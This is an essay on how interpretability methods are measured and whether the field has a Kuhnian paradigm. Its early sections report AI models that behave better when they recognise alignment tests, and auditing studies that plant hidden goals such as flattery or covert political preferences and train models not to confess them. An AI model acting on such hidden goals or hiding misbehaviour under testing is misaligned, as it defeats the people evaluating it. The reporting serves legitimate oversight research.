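Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* extended the team's argument in December 2025. The team recommends that researchers choose a long-term goal and measure progress on a proxy task, a concrete test on current models that should track that goal. It now believes it learned little from its first months of work on reconstruction and sparsity, because it could not tell from a lower error what an SAE could do. It recommends judging even attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks by their results on tasks.

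Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's alignment tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The most effective vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The team warns that the effects of suppressing test awareness are hard to distinguish from side effects of the steering, so the 8% may not be exactly the rate for a model unaware of being tested.

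Proxy tasks can mislead, like other scores. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do well on a carelessly designed benchmark but miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that supports the new approach, considers this the approach's main risk. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that once a team measures both understanding and success at changing behaviour, the second measure displaces the first.

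The DeepMind team responds that a task can test understanding directly. A researcher can predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour, then test the prediction by making the change. Or one group can train a hidden goal into a model and ask another group to find it. This second exercise, called an auditing game, comes closest to giving discovery a measurable outcome.

### Finding planted behaviours

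Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in 2025 in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective that the organisers had trained into a model. Marks later noted that semantic search had proved a good alternative to SAEs in the same game, which makes the result weaker evidence for the usefulness of SAEs. Games with human players are also hard to repeat, because nobody can play again after learning the answer.

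Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They trained 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times for every tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and another model judged whether any was right.

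| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's activations. The five tools that use activations helped most with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The average success rate of these five tools on those models was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training against confession, the same tools did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than chat alone. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

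SAEs did help in some cases. With a model that was sceptical about AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and 8 of 16 using an SAE, whose active latents pointed to AI governance. It succeeded in 15 of 16 with each of two tools that only prompt the model. In another case, latents for competitive programming problems were a clear clue that the model cheated on coding tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions. The success rate therefore measures the tool and the agent together, and a better investigator might make better use of the same latents.

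How easily interpretability tools find a behaviour also depends on how the behaviour got into the model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this on 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as preferring Italian food or mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Four interpretability tools still found the quirk much more easily in some models than in others, and no training method was consistently easiest. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had mixed them into the model's normal training instead of adding them afterwards, and usually harder still when the model had learned them from another model's answers. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

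A high success rate in an auditing game may therefore come from an unrealistically easy target. The games are still useful for comparing tools, but only if the comparison covers several ways of planting a behaviour, as AuditBench does.

### Explaining behaviours nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched models' answers to real user prompts for unexpected behaviour, rather than using planted behaviours. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the output range of a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`, in 26 of 30 answers. The parameter names caused the mistake, which occurred in only 1 of 30 answers after the investigators renamed the parameters `a` and `b`.

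Each such experiment becomes a test question. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the original conversation and estimates the probability that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The test includes only edits that changed it by at least 50 points or by no more than 15, so the right answer is clear. The predictor works either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools: an SAE with labelled latents, an activation oracle, or a natural-language autoencoder. The last two describe activations in ordinary language.

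None of the tools helped. On 1,294 questions about Gemma, they changed AUROC by −0.012 to +0.004 across all settings tested, and every confidence interval included zero. The result was the same for a second model and with predictors from two other companies. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not that one caused the other. The natural-language autoencoder's outputs included such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

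This test partly answers the discovery objection, because the correct answers come from the model's behavior rather than from a human definition of a concept. However, it excludes steering and patching, since the predictor could read activations but not change them, and some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues contrast their result with the clear benefits that such tools had shown in earlier auditing games, but the contrast is small for SAEs, which added little in AuditBench.

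The tools may still be better at suggesting explanations than at choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues checked this against four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. The researchers described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five hypotheses. The published cause was among the first three in 74 of 80 attempts.

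The experiment covered only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier. But it shows what a capable model would guess without the tool, a baseline that claims of discovery usually lack. It doesn't cover cases where nobody has noticed the behaviour yet, such as a search through thousands of conversations for unusual latents. Karvonen and colleagues accept that this is a real use and that they did not test it.

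### Interpretability in system cards

Developers already rely on interpretability tools when they assess new models. Karvonen and colleagues cite the system cards, or safety reports, that Anthropic published for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for things the models did not put into words, such as awareness of being tested, reasoning about a grader and negative emotions. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

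SAEBench, MIB and AxBench do not test for any of these things, so a good score on them would be weak evidence that such a finding is right. The change from 0% to 8% in Sonnet 4.5 came from Anthropic's own alignment tests, so another laboratory would need access to the same model and tests to compare its tools on that figure. Karvonen and colleagues propose their prediction task as a substitute because it also involves explaining why a model did something, but with answers that can be checked. Success on it would justify somewhat more trust in a tool on the questions in system cards, but only if the causes that prompt edits can reveal resemble the hidden ones that developers are looking for.

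## Do disputed metrics show a paradigm or the lack of one?

Researchers have disputed every family of scores for interpretability methods, from reconstruction error to auditing games. Olah and colleagues call the field "pre-paradigmatic", which suggests that such disputes will last until it finds common foundations. Sharkey thinks the field has always had foundations and that some of them are now failing. Both views draw on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who expected disputes over standards in either situation.

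### Kuhn on disputes over standards

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn used "paradigm" to mean an achievement impressive enough to draw researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them problems to solve. One of his examples of research without a paradigm is the study of electricity in the early eighteenth century, when there were almost as many theories as important experimenters. One group thought attraction was the basic effect and repulsion was a mechanical rebound. A second group thought both were basic, and a third thought electricity was a fluid that flowed through conductors. Each theory explained only some of the effects well. With no agreement on which observations mattered, almost none of the early accounts mentioned that chaff attracted to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again.

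Researchers who thought electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar won over most of the field, although his theory could not account for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. Researchers then stopped arguing about foundations and turned to more precise and specialised work, which Kuhn calls normal science. Its problems are puzzles because researchers take the paradigm for granted while they look for a solution. Colleagues blame a failure to find one on the researcher rather than the theory.

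In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn distinguished the whole set of beliefs, values and techniques that a community shares from one part of it, the solved problems that he now called exemplars. Physics students often understand a chapter but can't do the exercises at the end until they see how each one resembles a problem they have already solved. Established scientists do this too. Huygens analysed a swinging solid body by treating it as many of Galileo's ideal pendulums joined together, and Daniel Bernoulli later used Huygens's solution to model water flowing from a hole. The circuit for the Mary and John sentences plays a similar role in interpretability, because later researchers reuse its task, methods and criteria. But Kuhn's exemplars are solutions that the community accepts, whereas this circuit failed all three of Shi and colleagues' statistical tests.

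Every paradigm faces anomalies, or results that don't fit it, and most cause no alarm. For sixty years, calculations from Newton's theory gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point where the moon comes closest to the earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but in 1750 Clairaut showed that the mathematics used to apply it was at fault. A crisis usually begins only when an anomaly goes unsolved for so long, or matters so much, that leading researchers concentrate on it and their partial solutions diverge. They then express discontent, debate fundamentals and turn to philosophy. The crisis ends when ordinary research solves the problem, or when researchers set it aside for a later generation or adopt a new paradigm.

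Disputes over standards can mean that a field has no paradigm yet or that its paradigm is in crisis. According to Kuhn, such disputes are frequent and deep before a field has a paradigm, and do more to define schools than to produce agreement. They almost disappear during normal science and return in a crisis. Research in a crisis looks much like pre-paradigm research, except that the disagreement is smaller and more clearly defined.

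In both situations the disputes are hard to settle because a paradigm comes with its own standards. Before Lavoisier, chemists expected a theory to explain the qualities of substances, and phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble each other. Lavoisier's chemistry did not explain the resemblance, but for much of the nineteenth century chemists did not count such a gap against a theory.

In the postscript, Kuhn also accepts that even the rival schools of an immature field have paradigms of a sort, so the question becomes what kind of paradigm a field has. He says a field matures when it acquires one that identifies challenging puzzles, supplies clues to solving them and ensures that clever researchers will succeed.

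### Measurement before theory

A year before the book, Kuhn published an essay on measurement in physics that bears more directly on benchmarks. He argues that scientists seldom discover a law by collecting measurements. They normally have to know what regularity they are looking for before they can design instruments to find it (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2013). Fisher's *Kuhn and Measurement* quotes a related remark, that scientists often can't get numbers that agree with theory until they know which numbers to expect.

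Even then the numbers never agree exactly, which Kuhn jokingly called the fifth law of thermodynamics. Bokulich and Bocchi, in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, explain that scientists aim for "reasonable agreement" and that the standard varies between fields. In spectroscopy it meant matching the first six or eight digits, but in the theoretical study of stellar magnitudes a factor of ten was often good enough. A gap becomes a serious anomaly if it persists after researchers have refined both the instruments and the calculations. Measurement contributes to discovery largely by showing where a theory fails.

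Researchers usually have no expected value to compare an interpretability score with. If a theory of how language models represent concepts predicted that a perfect SAE would have an autointerp score of 0.93, a score of 0.85 would show a fault in the SAE, and a score of 0.99 would show a fault in the test or the theory. Without such a theory, researchers can say only that one SAE scored higher than another.

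Expectations can also come from other measurements of the same quantity, as Bokulich and Bocchi point out. They describe how Raymond Birge, a physicist at Berkeley, compared three measurements of the speed of light in 1929:

| Method | Speed (km/s) | Stated error |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating mirror (Michelson) | 299,796 | ±4 |
| Electric waves along a wire (Mercier) | 299,700 | ±30 |
| Ratio of electrical units (Rosa and Dorsey), as reported | 299,710 | ±30 |
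| Ratio of electrical units, after Birge's correction | 299,790 | ±10 |

Mercier's result was 96 km/s below Michelson's, and Rosa and Dorsey's was 86 km/s below. Both gaps were about three times the stated error. After Birge's correction, Rosa and Dorsey's gap fell to 6 km/s, well within the error. Physicists agreed that all three experiments measured one constant, and they knew from theory how the ratio of electrical units depends on the speed of light. No theory connects an SAE's score on sparse probing with its score on RAVEL, so if the two disagree, researchers can't tell which score, if either, needs correcting.

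### The common task framework

Machine learning has made rapid progress with little theory, which is the best argument for treating benchmarks as a sign of maturity. In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), the statistician David Donoho attributes much of that progress to the common task framework. Following the linguist Mark Liberman, he describes it as a combination of public training data, competitors who attempt the same prediction task, and a referee who scores their entries on hidden test data. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, adopted the framework in the 1980s for speech and language technology, where funders had learned to distrust impressive demonstrations. Competitors could disagree about how people understand speech as long as they accepted the referee's error rate as the measure of success. Small gains added up because everyone could see which ideas had worked.

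Interpretability now has much of this infrastructure in MIB, a benchmark with fixed tasks and private test data. Mueller and colleagues said its results made them more confident that the field had made real progress, and methods such as DAS did beat simpler baselines on most of its tasks.

The audits support this view too. SAEBench's published procedures were precise enough to repeat, so Chanin could show that some of its scores were unreliable. Kuhn says that much of normal science consists of measuring more accurately the facts already known to matter, and he notes that some scientists, from Tycho Brahe onwards, owed great reputations to the precision of their methods.

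The comparison with speech recognition breaks down over the answer key, which interpretability lacks. Competition can therefore raise faithfulness scores without producing truer circuits.

Shared institutions are also weak evidence of a paradigm. Kuhn observes that specialist journals and societies usually appeared when a field first accepted a single paradigm, but adds that they later gained prestige of their own. He makes an exception for fields such as medicine and technology, which exist mainly to meet an outside need. Interpretability is partly such a field, because many of its researchers mainly want to make AI systems safer. A field of this kind could have good shared tests long before it has a shared theory.

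### An inherited paradigm in crisis

In a June 2025 post, Sharkey argues that interpretability inherited almost all of its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the study of the mind through artificial neural networks. Both fields already held that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that several representations can overlap in the same neurons.

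Interpretability's methods also resemble those of neuroscience. In 1959 Hubel and Wiesel worked out what single neurons do by finding the stimuli that excited each one most, much as interpretability researchers collect the texts that most activate a latent. Neuroscientists cool or burn parts of a brain to see what stops working, which resembles ablation in a model. Researchers in either field can contribute by finding one unit with a striking speciality, such as the brain cell that responded to Jennifer Aniston or the artificial neuron that responded to Donald Trump.

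Kuhn allows for such an inheritance. He exempts fields such as biochemistry, which arose by combining existing specialties, from the usual pre-paradigm stage. But this applies only when those specialties had already matured, and Sharkey himself says computational neuroscience hasn't made a huge amount of progress.

Within the inherited paradigm, Sharkey distinguishes smaller paradigms that he calls waves. During the first, from about 2012 to 2021, some deep-learning researchers doubted that networks contained any interesting structure, so finding and documenting such structure was a contribution in itself. Zeiler and Fergus, for example, visualised what the layers of an image classifier responded to. The wave ended in a crisis over neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Neuroscientists had described similar neurons perhaps as early as 1998, so Sharkey thinks the crisis arose because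 deep-learning researchers failed to borrow an existing idea.

The second wave began in 2022 with *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in small networks. SAEs followed as the practical remedy, and they too adapted a technique that neuroscientists had used since the 1990s. Some of the new problems behaved like Kuhn's puzzles. SAEs underestimated the strengths of their latents, for instance, and several groups designed variants to correct this. Sharkey lists others that remain unsolved or have only partial, conflicting solutions:

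- Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature.
- Some features seem to have several dimensions, and researchers have no general way to find them or their boundaries.
- Features lie in geometric patterns that the paradigm doesn't explain.
- Small dictionaries miss features, while latents in larger dictionaries can often be broken down further.
- Latents split into narrower ones and absorb parts of one another, which suggests that sparsity is the wrong thing to optimise.
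- It is unclear what it means for a representation to span several layers or attention heads.
- SAEs have given mixed results on practical tasks.

He thinks many of the other difficulties come from the definition of a feature. He dates the crisis to 2025 and says the last straw was the results after which Google DeepMind made SAE research a lower priority. He acknowledges that not everyone feels the crisis, and Kuhn would not expect everyone to. Einstein found an inconsistency in early quantum theory intolerable, while Bohr thought ordinary research would resolve it.

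Sharkey's candidate for a third wave is parameter decomposition, which takes apart a network's weights instead of its activations. The components must add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and as few as possible should be used on any one input. A feature is then a property of the input that activates one of these components. He expects the method to avoid splitting and absorption because components that must add up to a fixed set of weights have less freedom than an SAE's latents, which can always be made sparser or more numerous. When he wrote, the method was not yet robust or scalable enough to test this convincingly.

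The conclusion depends on which viewpoint one takes, and Sharkey concedes that this choice is subjective. Someone could validly call interpretability pre-paradigmatic if they see it as part of machine learning, where researchers have had to fight for its recognition as a legitimate subfield and establish agreed facts, concepts and practices. Sharkey prefers the neuroscience view, partly because of how he came to the field.

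### The case that no framework is good enough

Many who replied to Sharkey accepted his list of problems but not his optimism about what the field had inherited. One, who had written on the subject before, preferred to say that the field lacks good paradigms. Another wanted to keep a separate term for fields that have no satisfactory framework for their most important problems, because lacking one should affect how people do research and build up the field.

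Sharkey attributes the slow progress of computational neuroscience to the difficulty of working on brains. Adam Shai replied that artificial networks are easy to experiment on, and that limited progress with them is weak evidence that the framework is wrong. He also found parameter decomposition less novel than it sounds, since he could restate much of the argument for it with activations in place of parameters. Someone else asked whether the method might leave one large component that nobody could explain.

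The available candidates provide the strongest support for this position. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic published a mathematical framework that breaks down the computation of attention heads, and others still build on it. But it describes a model through products of very large matrices, which is too low a level for questions about the model's knowledge or goals.

The linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent features as directions, is closer to the right level for a paradigm, but it is hard to test because "feature" has no agreed definition. Suppose a researcher looks for a direction that represents irony and finds none. The example texts may have been poor, the model may represent irony in a more complicated shape, or irony may not be one of its features. If researchers instead define a feature as whatever a model represents by a direction, the hypothesis becomes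 true by definition.

The superposition hypothesis can explain why some neurons have several meanings, and the SAEs it inspired have many latents that people can label. But an SAE could also produce such latents by simply sorting the inputs into groups. For example, if a network sees only red circles, red squares and blue circles, an SAE with one latent for each kind of object would be sparse and easy to label, and could reconstruct the activations well. It would still miss colour and shape, the properties that make up the objects.

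Shai suspected that people who call features the basic units of a network often mean representations, or even just SAE latents. If so, two researchers can agree that features are the basic units and still expect an SAE score to measure different things.

Other replies disputed where the field's ideas came from. A commenter with a background in neuroscience noted that the shared ideas mostly date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when neuroscience, psychology and AI overlapped. The commenter added that almost every experimental science removes or increases something to see what happens. Another complained that the field had neglected older work on explainable machine learning, where similar methods had already failed, and recommended Jonas and Kording's *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017).

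Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated chip running three video games. Disabling certain transistors stopped one game but not the others. These transistors are part of general-purpose circuitry, but a neuroscientist might conclude from this result that they are specialised for that game. The methods found patterns but did not reveal how the chip processes information. This is a reason not to rely on the inherited standards, which here favoured a misleading explanation of a system that engineers understand completely.

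Sharkey answered that the current ideas are probably closer to the right framework than Shai thinks. He doubted that calling the field "pre-paradigmatic" rather than "in a poor paradigm" would much change what researchers should do. The distinction does affect how to interpret a failed metric, because a shared framework gives people a common basis for deciding what went wrong.

### Thermometers without a theory of heat

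The history of thermometry suggests that researchers can improve a measure and a concept together, starting without a good version of either. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher of science Hasok Chang asks how anyone could have known a thermometer was right. A mercury thermometer with evenly spaced marks is accurate only if mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, but checking this requires already knowing the temperature. Makers could mark mercury and alcohol thermometers so that they agreed in melting ice and boiling water, but the two disagreed at temperatures in between, and their readings alone couldn't establish which was wrong.

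Investigators began with the sensation of heat, which was good enough to show that a liquid rises in a tube as its surroundings get warmer. The tube proved more consistent than the hand, so they used it to correct the sensations that had first justified it. In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault compared instruments without relying on a theory of heat, by varying the construction of thermometers of one type and checking whether they still agreed. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass diverged at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed more closely. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature through thermodynamics, and physicists corrected the air thermometer to match. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration.

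The comparison with interpretability is only an analogy, but it suggests that a flawed score is worth having if it helps researchers build a better one, and that a clear definition of a feature may come late. Training an SAE with several seeds resembles Regnault's test, and neither can reveal an error shared by all the instruments or training runs.

Temperature measurement also had a better starting point, because people's sense of hot and cold was crude but mostly right. Interpretability researchers have no comparable sense of which features a model contains, and people find plausible meanings even in arbitrary directions. A first standard can be so poor that correcting it doesn't produce a better one.

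### Four observable differences

Sharkey and his critics disagree mainly about whether the field's foundations were ever solid enough to break down. By the argument from common tasks, the field needs only a way of judging methods that everyone accepts, while by the thermometry analogy it needs measures that improve with each correction. The table uses Kuhn's terms to show what each view would lead us to expect from researchers when a method loses a comparison or a metric turns out to be flawed.

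| | Normal research | Crisis in a shared paradigm | No shared paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the losers accept the result? | Yes, and they improve their methods | They used to, but some now reject the test | Each group prefers its own test |
| Do metrics agree on rankings? | Yes, within a known error | On routine cases, but not on the anomalies | Rarely, and nobody knows how closely they should |
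| Do researchers repair a failed metric or change the goal? | They repair it | Repairs multiply, and some researchers change the goal | Each group pursues its own goal |
| Do researchers agree on what they are scoring? | Yes, and they seldom discuss it | They used to, but now debate it | They never have |

Teams that lose on a shared benchmark may have good objections, so the content of the objections matters more than their number. A team that says the test set was too small still accepts this kind of test and wants a better version of it. If it says that its method was never meant for the task, the two sides disagree about standards. Kuhn expects them to talk past each other then, because each will judge the methods by criteria that its own methods largely meet.

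Agreement on rankings matters only between metrics that are supposed to measure the same thing. One method may reconstruct activations better while another produces latents that are easier to describe, just as one theory can be more accurate than another but less simple. Kuhn treats such conflicts as an ordinary part of science. Two tests of whether a latent matches a concept should agree, apart from noise. But agreement is weaker evidence for the tests than disagreement is against them, because both tests may share a flaw.

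**When a metric fails, researchers can repair it or change the goal.** Birge corrected a value for the speed of light without changing what physicists meant by it, whereas chemists after Lavoisier gave up trying to explain the colours and other qualities of substances. Thermometry falls between these cases, because correcting the instruments also changed the concept of temperature. Changing the goal can be reasonable, and chemists later returned to explaining those qualities with great success. But Kuhn warns that too much concern with useful problems can hold a science back if they lie far from its existing knowledge and techniques. A useful sign is whether the people who propose a new test can explain why the old one failed.

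Researchers may not agree on what they are scoring. Kuhn tells of an investigator who asked a physicist and a chemist whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. The chemist said yes, because it behaves like one in the kinetic theory of gases. The physicist said no, because it has no molecular spectrum. A benchmark for detecting molecules would have to count the atom as a molecule or not, so one of the two would consider its answer key wrong.

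Researchers can have this kind of agreement without agreeing on what things ultimately are. Early nineteenth-century chemists argued about whether atoms exist, but they all accepted the laws of constant and multiple proportions and used combining weights. Interpretability researchers could likewise postpone a final definition of a feature if they agreed on some measurable property of features and on which results would show that a method had got them wrong.
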